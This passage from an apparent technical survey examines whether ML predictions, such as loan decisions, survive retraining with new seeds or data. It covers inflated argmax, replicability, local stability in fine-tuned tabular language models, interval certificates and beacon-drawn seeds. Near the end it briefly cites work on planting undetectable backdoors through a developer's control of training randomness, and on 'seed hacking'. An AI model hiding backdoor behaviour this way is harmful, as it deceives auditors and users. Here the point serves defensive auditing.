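where dist is the ordinary straight-line distance from $w$ to the nearest list in the set.

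The table applies this to photographs of clothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that a clear winner needs a lead of 0.071.

| Shirt | Coat | Dress | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Shirt |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Shirt, coat |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Shirt, coat, dress |
| 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 | Shirt, coat |

In the last row, "dress" scores only 0.065 below the top labels. A simpler rule that returned every label within 0.071 of the top score would include it. The inflated argmax leaves it out because "dress" would have to overtake two labels at once, which takes a change of 0.111. In a simulation with 100 labels, the inflated argmax returned, on average, fewer than half as many labels as the simpler rule. Soloff and colleagues also prove that no rule with the same guarantee returns a single label more often, provided that it always includes the top label and treats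 all labels alike.

The guarantee is that two score lists less than $\varepsilon$ apart always have at least one returned label in common. If retraining changes the scores in the second row to 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15, the ordinary rule switches from "shirt" to "coat", but the inflated argmax still returns both. Combined with the result on bagging, this means that removing a random record leads to two sets with no label in common with probability at most

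$$\delta=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}}\cdot\frac{1-1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, which has small clothing photographs in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They compared a single network with an average of 1,000 networks, each trained on half the images, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05. They removed each of 500 randomly chosen training images in turn and checked whether the new answer shared any label with the old one. The last column below gives the share of removals that left no common label, for the test image where this share was highest.

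| Method | Correct single label | Average number of labels | Conflicts on the worst image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| 1,000 networks, argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| 1,000 networks, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Averaging and the inflated argmax together removed every conflict on the 10,000 photographs, and the answer was almost always a single label. Neither method was enough alone. With averaging and the ordinary argmax, one photograph's label still changed after 483 of the 500 removals.

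The absence of conflicts is an experimental finding about this dataset and network, which the theorem does not guarantee. The 0.6% limit on conflicts that Soloff and colleagues calculate applies to the ideal average. Their version for $B$ networks replaces the $1/(n-1)$ part of the bound with a sum that includes $16e^2/B$. For 1,000 networks this gives a limit of about 43, which is useless because the share of conflicts can't exceed 1. A guarantee of 5% would take nearly a million networks.

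With only two labels, the bank can get a usable guarantee from the earlier bound on scores. Suppose it returns both labels for any applicant whose average score is between 0.442 and 0.558. The average would then have to change by at least 0.116 to switch the answer between "approve" and "refuse". With 1,000 networks and 10,000 records, such a switch happens at most 10% of the time, even if the bank removes a random record and draws new seeds and bags. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles make opposite answers rare with only ten networks, but their guarantee covers only the random choices that the bank varied between those networks.

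Sharing one label is also a weak form of agreement. "Shirt" and "shirt or coat" count as compatible, although someone sorting clothes would treat them differently. Soloff and colleagues describe this as the minimum users should expect and leave stricter measures for future work.

### Replicability holds the seed fixed

Removing one record is a small change. In 2022, Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell defined a stronger property called replicability, which allows the whole dataset to change. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, state it as follows. A learning algorithm $A$ is $\rho$-replicable if, for every source of data $D$,

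$$\Pr_{S,S'\sim D^m,\;r}\left[A(S;r)=A(S';r)\right]\ge 1-\rho$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are two independent datasets of $m$ records from the same source, and $r$ is a string of random numbers that both runs share. Suppose two banks with the same kinds of customers each collect their own loan records, agree to use seed 1, and train a model. If their method is 0.05-replicable, they get exactly the same model at least 95% of the time.

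Replicability means that a method gives the same result when the training data change but the seed stays fixed. The question about seeds holds the data fixed and changes the seed, so a method can pass one test and fail the other. An algorithm that ignored its data and approved everyone if the seed was odd and no one if it was even would be perfectly replicable, yet each applicant's result would depend entirely on the seed. With logistic regression and a deterministic optimiser, predictions depend on the data but not on the seed. A proof of replicability therefore doesn't show whether another seed would have changed an applicant's result.

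### Why full replicability is often impossible

Replicability is very hard to achieve, even for simple rules. For example, a bank might approve everyone with an income above some cutoff and want to learn the best cutoff from its records. If incomes can be any real number, no replicable algorithm can learn such a cutoff for every source of data.

The obstacle is the Littlestone dimension, which measures how many questions someone could ask without the earlier answers settling the next one. If the questioner asks whether the rule approves an income of $50,000 and the answer is yes, the cutoff could still be anywhere below that, so the next question can be about $25,000. If incomes can be any real number, the questioner can keep halving the range forever, so the dimension is infinite. With only 1,000 possible incomes, the dimension is nine and replicable learning is possible, but the amount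 of data needed grows with the number of possible inputs.

Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, show that when the dimension is infinite, no replicable algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Since neural networks with real-valued inputs can represent income cutoffs, no method of training them can be both accurate and fully replicable for every source of data. A method might still be replicable for a particular bank's data.

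### How many shared random numbers replication takes

Even where replicability is possible, the two runs need some random numbers in common. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Two people who toss the same coin many times will get slightly different estimates. Rounding to the nearest tenth can make the estimates agree, but it doesn't always. If the true figure is 0.55 and both estimates are within 0.05 of it, one person may report 0.5 and the other 0.6.

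No other rule for choosing the answer avoids this. In a long row of coins, each very slightly more biased than the last, neighbouring coins produce any given sequence of tosses with almost the same probability. An algorithm that nearly always gave one fixed answer for each coin would therefore have to give neighbours the same answer, and so give the same answer all along the row. That answer would be wrong for at least one end.

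Dixon and colleagues propose two measures of how far a task is from perfect replicability. List complexity is the number of different answers that repeated runs may give, which is two for the rounded coin. Certificate complexity is the number of random bits that the runs must share to agree. Here "certificate" means the shared random string, not a stability certificate for a prediction.

Hopkins and Moran relate certificate complexity to how well an algorithm can replicate without shared randomness. For any non-trivial task, there is a data source on which two runs without shared randomness agree at most about half the time. If $\eta$ is the highest probability of agreement that can be guaranteed for such runs, then the number of shared bits needed to agree more than half the time is between $\log_2(1/\eta)$ and $\log_2(1/\eta) + 1$.

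Their proof shows why a few shared random bits help so much. Suppose that, for any source of data, an algorithm gives some particular output at least a quarter of the time. Two teams each run it many times on their own data from that source and estimate how often each output appears. They use six shared random bits to choose one of 64 closely spaced thresholds just below 1/4. Each team then reports the first output on an agreed list whose estimated frequency is above the threshold. The teams can report different outputs only if the threshold is very close to the true frequency of some output. At most three of the 64 thresholds can be that close, so the teams agree about 95% of the time.

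### Replicating one prediction at a time

An applicant doesn't need two banks to have identical models, only to make the same decision about the loan. Hopkins and colleagues define this weaker property as pointwise replicability. For every source of data and every input $x$,

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\left[A(S;r)(x)\neq A(S';r)(x)\right]<\rho$$

They prove that any learning algorithm, including one for income cutoffs, can be turned into a pointwise replicable one. For a yes-or-no decision, the main part of their method has four steps:

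1. Train $T$ models, each on a new dataset from the same source.
2. Calculate the share of them, $\hat q(x)$, that would approve applicant $x$.
3. Use the shared random numbers to draw a threshold $u(x)$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each different input gets its own threshold.
4. Approve the applicant if $\hat q(x)$ is at least $u(x)$.

Two banks that follow these steps with the same thresholds will get slightly different shares, say 0.79 and 0.82. They make different decisions only if the threshold falls between those two numbers, which has a probability of 0.03. In general, if a share $q$ of all possible models would approve the applicant, the probability that the banks disagree is at most

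$$\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{T}}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{2T}}$$

With 200 models each, the banks disagree about any given applicant at most 5% of the time. Reducing this to 1% takes 5,000 models.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 would not give this guarantee. If exactly half of all models would approve an applicant, each bank's share of approving models would be equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, so the banks would disagree about half the time, however many models they trained. A random threshold is unlikely to be close to any particular applicant's share.

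### Inputs that come up often

With random thresholds, the method makes as many errors on average as the individual models, but an unlucky set of thresholds can make its predictions much less accurate if there are only a few different inputs.

Hopkins and colleagues give an example that an anonymous reviewer used to find a mistake in an earlier version of their proof. Suppose there are only two kinds of loan applicant, equally common, and all of them would repay. The learning algorithm can choose between two models, each of which wrongly refuses one kind and approves the other, so the best possible error rate is 50%. If the algorithm picks each model half the time, half of the trained models approve each kind of applicant, and the random thresholds decide each kind by a separate coin toss. Both tosses come out as "refuse" one time in four, and then every decision is wrong.

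With thousands of rare inputs, bad luck on some would be balanced by good luck on others. Hopkins and colleagues therefore treat frequent inputs separately. Their algorithm first looks for inputs that each make up more than a certain share of the data, roughly $\alpha^2$ if the error rate is to be within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Each of these appears many times in the data, so the algorithm can take its label directly from the recorded outcomes. Both steps again use shared random cutoffs, so that two runs are likely to treat the same input in the same way. A bank that records exact incomes and debts would have few applicants with identical details, but one that asks only five yes-or-no questions would have 32 possible inputs, most of which could be frequent.

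### The cost in data

The method needs a lot of data because each of the $T$ models must learn from new records. The amount depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary learning takes about $d/\alpha^2$ records to come within $\alpha$ of the best error rate in the class. The pointwise replicable version takes

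$$\frac{d}{\rho^2\alpha^2}+\frac{1}{\rho^2\alpha^4}$$

For $\rho = 0.05$, the first term is 400 times the ordinary amount. Hopkins and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this term, up to logarithmic factors. The second term comes from labelling the frequent inputs, and nobody knows whether it is necessary.

A bank with one file of loans could use the same thresholds with 200 networks trained on that file from different seeds. The 5% bound would then cover repeating the whole procedure with 200 new seeds, but no longer with new data.

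Hopkins and colleagues also study two other ways of weakening replicability. Approximate replicability requires two models to agree on most inputs, and is possible for every class of models that ordinary methods can learn. Semi-replicability still requires identical models, but lets the runs share some unlabelled data, such as a list of applicants without their repayment records. This makes income cutoffs learnable, although the number of labelled records needed grows with $d^2$ instead of $d$.

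### Why the random numbers have to be shared

Pointwise replicability is also impossible without shared randomness. Hopkins and colleagues prove this by turning the label of a single input into a biased coin.

Suppose a share $\theta$ of one kind of applicant repay. An accurate algorithm must almost always approve these applicants if $\theta$ is well above one half, and almost always refuse them if it is well below. As $\theta$ increases, the probability of approval changes smoothly, because a tiny change in $\theta$ hardly changes the data. This probability starts near 0 and ends near 1, so for some value of $\theta$ it must equal one half, and two independent runs then disagree half the time.

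More data makes the change from "refuse" to "approve" steeper, but there is always a crossing point. With shared random numbers, the crossing point is random but the same for both runs, so it is unlikely to be near the true $\theta$. Approximate replicability also needs shared randomness. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for all but the simplest classes of models, two runs without it can't be guaranteed to agree on even half of the data.

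### What an agreed threshold leaves to chance

Suppose 80% of all possible networks would approve an applicant. Under the method of Hopkins and colleagues, the bank approves the loan if the random threshold is below about 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Two decisions made with independent thresholds therefore differ with probability $2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32$, as often as the decisions of two single networks.

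The applicant's result is as arbitrary as before, but the arbitrary part is now a threshold that the bank can publish. Anyone who repeats the procedure with that threshold will almost certainly get the same decision. The applicant can also see that the threshold was 0.85 and that most other thresholds would not have led to a refusal.

A majority vote would treat this applicant better, since a majority of 200 networks would approve the loan almost every time. The bank could get some of this benefit by drawing thresholds only between 0.4 and 0.6. It would then nearly always approve the applicant, but decisions in close cases would be up to five times as likely to change when the procedure is repeated, so the bank would need 25 times as many networks to keep the same limit. The guarantee on accuracy would also weaken. Thresholds drawn between 0 and 1 give an expected error rate equal to the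 networks' average, while the narrower range guarantees only that the error rate is at most two and a half times that average, because every wrong decision requires at least 40% of the networks to be wrong.

### Three ways to treat a near tie

The bank could handle a close case by abstaining, returning several labels or using an agreed random threshold. The table shows how often retraining with new seeds would change what happens to an applicant. For selective ensembles, a switch between an answer and an abstention counts as a change. The figures for an agreed threshold are upper limits.

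| Share of networks that approve | Single networks | Selective ensembles of 20 | 200 networks, same threshold | 200 networks, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8% | 5% | About 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 31% | 4% | About 32% |
| 97% | 6% | Below 0.1% | 2% | About 6% |

Abstention works well when the networks are evenly split or nearly unanimous, but badly in between. The agreed threshold doesn't have this weakness and gives every applicant a decision, but it protects applicants only as long as it stays the same.

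Returning several labels is most useful when there are many possible labels. A doctor who learns that a scan shows one of two diseases out of fifty knows much more than one whose software abstains. For a loan, "approve or refuse" contains no more information than an abstention, and someone still has to decide. An applicant near the boundary between getting one label and getting two may also get a different set after retraining. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the two sets have a label in common.

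Of the three, only an agreed threshold always leads to a single decision without a human reviewer. It also gives each different input its own draw, with a chance of approval equal to the share of networks that would approve it. This partly answers Kulynych and colleagues' objection that random noise in training is not a fair lottery.

However, the lottery is easy to rig unless the bank commits to the random numbers before it sees the applications and can later prove that it used them. If 48% of networks would approve applicant B, a loan officer who wanted to help B could keep drawing new thresholds until one led to an approval, and would have a 96% chance of getting one within five draws.

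## What can be certified from a single trained model

A selective ensemble at the 5% level needs at least six networks, and an agreed threshold works best with hundreds. Training that many takes a lot of computing when each run is slow. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) needed 3.5 hours to train one model on hospital records, so 40 models would have taken over five days. A bank whose model is slow to train might therefore want to judge from that model alone whether another training run would give the same answer.

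### Why the model's own score is not enough

A model's score could substitute for retraining, since an applicant scored 0.99 seems less likely to get a different label from a retrained model than one scored 0.55. Hamman and colleagues tested this on language models that read a table one row at a time, as text such as "The age is 35." For each dataset, they fine-tuned the same language model 40 times with different random seeds. With 128 training examples from German Credit, two models disagreed on 6% of people on average, and 17% of people did not get the same label from all 40 models.

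The researchers then ranked people by one model's score and by how often the 40 models disagreed about them, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For German Credit, the correlation was 0.99 with 64 training examples but 0.57 with 128. For a dataset that rates cars, it was 0.26 with 128 examples. The score can therefore be an excellent or a poor guide to stability, and the bank can't tell which without retraining.

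Experiments on artificial data with two inputs suggest a reason. The fine-tuned models had small patches of the wrong label inside regions where they should have been confident, and the patches moved when the random seed changed.

### Checking the neighbourhood of an input

If such patches are the problem, it helps to look at the points around an applicant. A language model first converts text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Hamman and colleagues pick $k$ random points $x_i$ within a small distance $\sigma$ of the applicant's embedding $x$ and run the model on each. If $f$ is the model's score for the label it predicts at $x$, the local stability is

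$$S(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|f(x)-f(x_i)\right|$$

The first term is the average score nearby, and the second is a penalty for variation. Suppose an applicant scores 0.90 and five neighbours score 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.80. Their average is 0.80 and the average absolute difference from 0.90 is 0.12, so the local stability is 0.68. An applicant who scores only 0.80 has a higher local stability, 0.80, if all the neighbours also score 0.80.

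The table shows how well three measures from a single model matched the disagreement among the 40 retrained models. The dropout method is explained below.

| Dataset | Training examples | Model's own score | Dropout | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 128 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Heart disease | 128 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Bank marketing | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes | 128 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
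| German Credit | 128 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Car ratings | 128 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Car ratings | 512 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

Local stability did best on five of the six datasets with 128 examples, often by a wide margin. It did worst on the car ratings with 512 examples, so it isn't reliably better than the model's own score. It also depends on the distance $\sigma$, because neighbours that are too close add nothing to that score, and those too far away no longer resemble the applicant.

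Hamman and colleagues report that 22% of hospital predictions had a score below 0.75 but a local stability of at least 0.75, which can't be right as described. Under their formula, a neighbour that scores higher than the original input contributes exactly $f(x)$ to the average and one that scores lower contributes less, so local stability can never exceed the score. Their claim that 20% of predictions were confident but unstable comes from the same breakdown, and they did not check it by retraining.

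Using a single model also saves less time than a comparison with 100 models suggests, because the bank doesn't need that many. On the census data, training and running 100 models took 551 minutes, while training one model and computing its local stability scores took 24. At the same speed, ten models would take about 55 minutes, and the proven error limit of a selective ensemble would apply to their votes.

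### What the guarantee for local stability covers

Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that the scores of the fine-tuned models average out to those of a "target model", so its score $\bar f(x)$ is the average over all fine-tuning runs. Then

$$\Pr\left[\bar f(x)\ge S(x)-\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-e^{-k\varepsilon^2/32}$$

for every $\varepsilon$ above a minimum of roughly $2(\alpha+t\sigma)$. Here $\alpha$ limits how far a fine-tuned model's scores near $x$ are, on average, from the target model's, and $t$ does the same for their slopes.

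With the 30 neighbours used in the experiments, this guarantees very little. If an applicant's local stability is 0.8, the bank can set $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and conclude that the average score is at least 0.5, but only with a guaranteed probability of 8%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 1,066 neighbours.

The guarantee also covers only the average score, while the bank wants to know about labels. Even with an average of 0.8, up to 40% of runs could score below 0.5 and produce a refusal, if the rest scored close to 1. To be sure that 95% of runs produce an approval, the bank would need an average of at least 0.975. Proving an average that high with 95% confidence would take a local stability of 1, the maximum, and more than 150,000 neighbours.

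The most serious difficulty is $\alpha$, because it measures how much the fine-tuned models differ near this applicant, which is what the bank wanted to find out. Suppose half of all seeds produce models that score everyone near the applicant at 0.9, and the other half produce models that score them at 0.1. If the bank's model comes from the first half, its local stability is 0.9. The average score is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.4, so $\varepsilon$ must be above 0.8. The theorem then guarantees only that the average score is at least about 0.1, which is too weak to be useful. A bank that assumed a small $\alpha$ would declare the approval stable even though half of all seeds lead to a refusal.

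Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can't be computed directly. Local stability can help a bank choose which cases to check by retraining, but it doesn't certify that a prediction is stable.

### Making alternative models with dropout

Another approach that takes little compute is to alter the trained model itself. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) take a trained network and either set some of its weights to zero at random or multiply each weight by a random number close to 1. They repeat this many times, keep the altered networks whose loss is close enough to the original's, and check whether their predictions conflict. Unlike ordinary dropout, these changes are made after training, so the method requires no retraining.

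On six datasets of financial and medical records, producing a model with dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining. The altered networks stayed within one percentage point of the original's accuracy, and they mostly revealed more conflicts than retrained networks held to the same tolerance. Dropout found many conflicts on the bank marketing and mammography data, where retraining found almost none.

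Those extra conflicts are real conflicts between models in the Rashomon set, but they don't show that another seed would change anyone's result. The altered networks come from a distribution that the researchers chose, not from the distribution of models that the training pipeline produces. If 10% of altered networks refuse an applicant, the share of retrained networks that would refuse the same applicant could be 0% or 40%.

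Dropout can also miss conflicts, so finding none doesn't certify a prediction. For very large networks, Hsu and colleagues warn that it may reach only models close to the original and do worse than retraining. They suggest training a few networks from different seeds and applying dropout to each. They also prove that if the noise is weak enough, an altered model's loss will probably stay within the tolerance, but the proof doesn't cover the model's label for a particular applicant.

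### Advice that survives retraining

When a bank refuses an applicant, it sometimes provides a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval, such as an income $5,000 higher. By the time the applicant earns the extra money, the bank may have retrained its network and may refuse again based on the new network's prediction.

Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, address this by returning to retraining. They train a set of models with new seeds, data or settings and adjust the suggested change until enough of the models give the desired prediction. If all 20 out of 20 do, their Bayesian method gives 95% confidence that at least about 91% of all such models would. The earlier calculation gave only 86% for 20 models in full agreement, because it made no prior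 assumption about which agreement rates are likely. The method fits the suggestion to one particular set of models, so fresh models would give a fairer test, although the stated limits held in the researchers' experiments.

The bank still has to train several models. Some alternatives that Stępka and colleagues review need only one model, because they assume retraining moves the weights by no more than a fixed amount. A new seed can easily move them further.

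### Following every possible weight through training

A more rigorous approach is to update an interval of possible values for each weight at every training step, as in the method described earlier for changes in the data. If a weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, their product is between 0.8 and 1.2. The same arithmetic gives intervals for the network's outputs, the loss gradients and the updated weights. After the last step, the bank computes an interval for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for "refuse" is above the highest possible score for "approve", every network with weights in these intervals predicts "refuse" for the applicant. Otherwise the method doesn't certify the refusal.

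Three methods are meant to show that altered training data could not have changed a prediction. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz introduced one in *FullCert* (2024), and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues introduced another, Abstract Gradient Training, in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). In *MIBP-Cert* (2024), Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz replaced simple interval arithmetic with an exact optimisation at each step.

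None of them certifies a prediction against a new seed, because they all begin with one particular set of starting weights.

| Method | What may vary | Starting weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | Small errors in all the training data and in the new input | One set per certificate | Part of the fixed training algorithm |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Altered, added or removed records | Fixed by assumption | Fixed by assumption |
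| MIBP-Cert | Any errors that a set of equations can describe | Given in the definition of a certificate | Part of the fixed training algorithm |

The definition in *MIBP-Cert* makes the condition explicit. Given starting weights $\theta_0$, a training algorithm $A$ and a set $\mathcal D$ of possible datasets, a certificate for input $x$ and correct label $y$ guarantees that

$$f_{\theta'}(x)=y\quad\text{for every } D'\in\mathcal D,\ \text{where } \theta'=A(D',\theta_0)$$

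Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of that method in *Abstract Gradient Training* and likewise warn that certificates hold only when their assumptions do. The method is still useful for bounding the effect of changed data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), for example, applies it to every dataset that differs from the original in at most $k$ records.

The share of test points that FullCert can certify depends on the random seed. Lorenz and colleagues ran it with ten seeds on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interleaved half circles. With input errors of up to 0.01, it certified the correct label for an average of 71.5% of test points, with a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points across seeds.

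MIBP-Cert raised the average to 81.4% but is much slower. Even with far smaller errors in the data, one pass took 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. The networks in its timing tests had at most 152 weights.

Within these limits, the guarantees can be useful. Lorenz and colleagues applied MIBP-Cert to a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had not answered the questions on mental health. For 98.6% of the test predictions, the method proved that the prediction would have been the same whatever the missing answers were. Only about 56% of these certified predictions were correct. A bank with gaps in its loan records could use the method to check whether the missing data might change its predictions.

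### Starting from a range of weights

In principle, the same methods could start from a range of initial weights. Sosnin and colleagues note that they could relax their assumptions, but that this would take more computation and loosen the bounds. Two examples with a single weight show when starting from a range works.

Take the loss $L(w)=(w-3)^2/2$, which has one minimum, at 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step changes the weight to

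$$w-0.1(w-3)=0.9w+0.3$$

Each step brings any two runs 10% closer together. If the starting weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, then after 50 steps the interval of possible weights has shrunk to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its original width and runs from about 2.98 to 2.99. This proves that the starting weight hardly affects the weight after 50 steps.

The proof depends on how the interval is updated. The weight appears twice in $w-0.1(w-3)$, and simple interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated numbers, so it adds the widths of the two terms. The interval then grows by 10% at each step when it should shrink by 10%, and after 50 steps it is 117 times its original width. Lorenz and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of FullCert, whose intervals can never shrink. MIBP-Cert avoids it by calculating the whole update at once.

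Even with an exact update, the interval widens for the earlier two-valley loss, $L(w)=(w^2-1)^2/4$, because runs approach −1 or 1 depending on which side of zero they start. If the starting weight is between −0.1 and 0.1, a valid interval has to contain both groups of runs, so its width grows from 0.2 to almost 2.

An interval that covers both valleys also contains the weights between them, where almost no run would end. Suppose the model approves an applicant whenever $w^2$ is above 0.5. Runs that end in either valley approve the applicant, so almost every seed gives the same answer. But the interval includes $w=0$, where the model refuses the applicant, so the method has to abstain.

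Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the predictions. If the starting intervals are the same for every neuron in a layer, the final intervals must contain every reordering of each trained network, and therefore also the average of those reorderings. In this averaged network, all the neurons in the layer are identical, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron could. The bank can certify a label only if the averaged network also predicts it.

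The bank could split the starting range into smaller pieces and follow each separately. In the example with two valleys, this would certify nearly all starting weights. But with 100 weights, cutting each range in half gives $2^{100}$ combinations. The starting ranges would also have to be wide. If a network's 30,000 starting weights come from a bell curve, each interval would have to extend about 5.1 standard deviations either side of zero to cover all of them at least 99% of the time.

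Interval bounds also get looser as networks get deeper or are trained for longer. According to Sosnin and colleagues, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, even when training starts from a single set of weights.

### Why some convex models have seed-free answers

Models whose loss has a single minimum don't need interval bounds. Ridge regression, for example, fits a weighted sum to the data and adds a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Hsu and colleagues give the standard formula for its best weights,

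$$w^*=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the recorded outcomes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The seed doesn't appear in the formula, so any run that reaches the minimum gives the same answer.

Logistic regression has no such formula, and gradient descent usually stops slightly short of the minimum. The bank can still get a certificate from one trained model if it adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. The penalty makes the curvature at least $\lambda$ in every direction, which limits the distance from the trained weights to the best ones:

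$$\|w-w^*\|\le\frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and training stops when the gradient has length 0.0001. The weights are then within 0.01 of the best ones. For an applicant whose input vector has length 5, the weighted sum is within 0.05 of the best model's. Any other run that stops at an equally small gradient also gives a sum within 0.05 of the best model's, so the two runs' sums differ by at most 0.1. If the bank's model gives this applicant a sum of 0.4 and the bank approves everyone above zero, it can certify from this one model, with no probability of error, that no choice of starting weights or data order could lead to a refusal.

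A convex loss can have many equally good minima, so convexity alone does not guarantee that a prediction is independent of the seed. For example, suppose a model that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is trained without a penalty on a single record with inputs (1, 0) and outcome 1. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 but never changes $w_2$, because the second input is zero. An applicant with inputs (1, 1) then gets a score of 1 plus the initial value of $w_2$, which depends on the seed. With a penalty, $w_2$ would shrink to zero and the score would no longer depend on the seed.

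### Very wide networks

This leftover effect of the starting weights also appears in the theory of very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, with suitably scaled weights and small learning steps, a network behaves throughout training like a model that is linear in its weights. If the loss is the squared error and training fits the records exactly, the final score for an applicant $x$ is

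$$f(x)=f_0(x)+a(x)^\top\left(y-f_0(X)\right)$$

where $f_0$ is the network's output before training and $a(x)$ is a list of numbers that depends on the inputs but not on the outcomes. In the infinite-width limit, $a(x)$ is the same for every seed, but $f_0$ is still random, so two seeds can give the applicant different scores.

The bank can remove that randomness with an auxiliary network, trained from the same starting weights but with every outcome replaced by zero. The auxiliary network's final score is $f_0(x)-a(x)^\top f_0(X)$. Subtracting this from the first network's score leaves $a(x)^\top y$, which does not contain $f_0$. In the example with one record, the auxiliary network would score the applicant at $w_2$, and subtracting that from $1+w_2$ would give 1 for every seed.

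In this idealised case, two training runs are enough to give an answer that does not depend on the seed. In a real network of finite width, $a(x)$ also varies with the seed and changes during training, so the subtraction removes only part of the randomness. To certify the result, the bank would need a proven bound on the remaining randomness for each applicant.

Interval bounds are unlikely to supply that limit, because they get looser as networks get wider. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates how loose they are for linear networks with random starting weights. With two layers and an internal width of 500, interval arithmetic gives an output range about 18 times as wide as the true one. With four layers, it is at least 300 times as wide.

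## Proving that a declared seed was the one used

Every certificate based on retraining assumes that the bank drew its seeds at random. A bank that wants a particular result can train many networks, keep one that gives that result and declare that network's seed. Repeating the training with that seed produces the same network, so it can't reveal that the bank tried others.

### How many tries it takes to find a result

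Suppose 10% of training runs would produce a network that rejects a certain applicant, and a manager at the bank wants a rejection. If the manager trains 20 networks with different seeds, the chance that at least one rejects the applicant is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. That network would look normal, since Jordan's results suggest that choosing a network for its decision on one applicant should barely change its accuracy on everyone else.

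If an applicant's agreement rate is at least $a$, the chance that $k$ fresh runs produce any other label is at most $1-a^k$.

| Agreement rate | Chance within 20 tries | Chance within 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 64% | 99% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 10% | 693 |

A high certified agreement rate therefore limits what the manager can achieve, provided that someone else drew the seeds for the certificate. But certifying a rate of 99% takes 299 unanimous runs, while at that rate the manager needs only 69 tries for an even chance of finding a run that gives a different result. Changing several people's results at once is much harder. If five applicants each have an independent 10% chance of refusal, only one run in 100,000 produces refusals for all five.

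A selective ensemble gives no protection if the bank can choose its members. An ensemble of ten drawn at random would refuse the first applicant about once in 110 million draws. But the bank could train about 90 networks, keep nine that refuse and one that approves, and present a nine-to-one vote for refusal with a p-value of 0.021.

Researchers can mislead readers in the same way. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes "seed hacking", reporting only the few seeds that make a new method look better than an old one. It also warns that private training needs a truly random seed. Differential privacy limits probabilities over random draws, so its limits no longer apply once someone has picked a draw for its result.

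A developer who controls the random numbers themselves can do more than search through seeds. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that the developer can then hide behaviour in a model even when someone else has fixed the data and the training algorithm. The random numbers should therefore come from a source the developer doesn't control.

### Drawing a seed that nobody can choose

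The bank can rule out a search by committing to everything else before it learns the seed. This relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. By publishing a file's hash, the bank commits to the file without showing it to anyone. The procedure has four steps:

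1. The bank publishes a statement $S$. It contains hashes of the loan records and the code, the training settings, the software version, and a future time for drawing the seed.
2. At that time, a randomness beacon, a public service that releases new random numbers on a schedule, publishes a value $R$. The seed is $\text{Hash}(S \,\|\, R)$, the hash of the two joined together.
3. The bank trains the network with this seed and records a hash of the weights at regular intervals.
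4. An auditor checks the records and code against $S$, recalculates the seed, repeats all or part of the run and compares the hashes.

The beacon project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed the formula for the seed as a way to choose what to audit. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) lists other precedents, including election audits that fix the list of ballots before drawing a public random sample from it. NIST's beacon releases 512 random bits every minute, far more than a seed needs.

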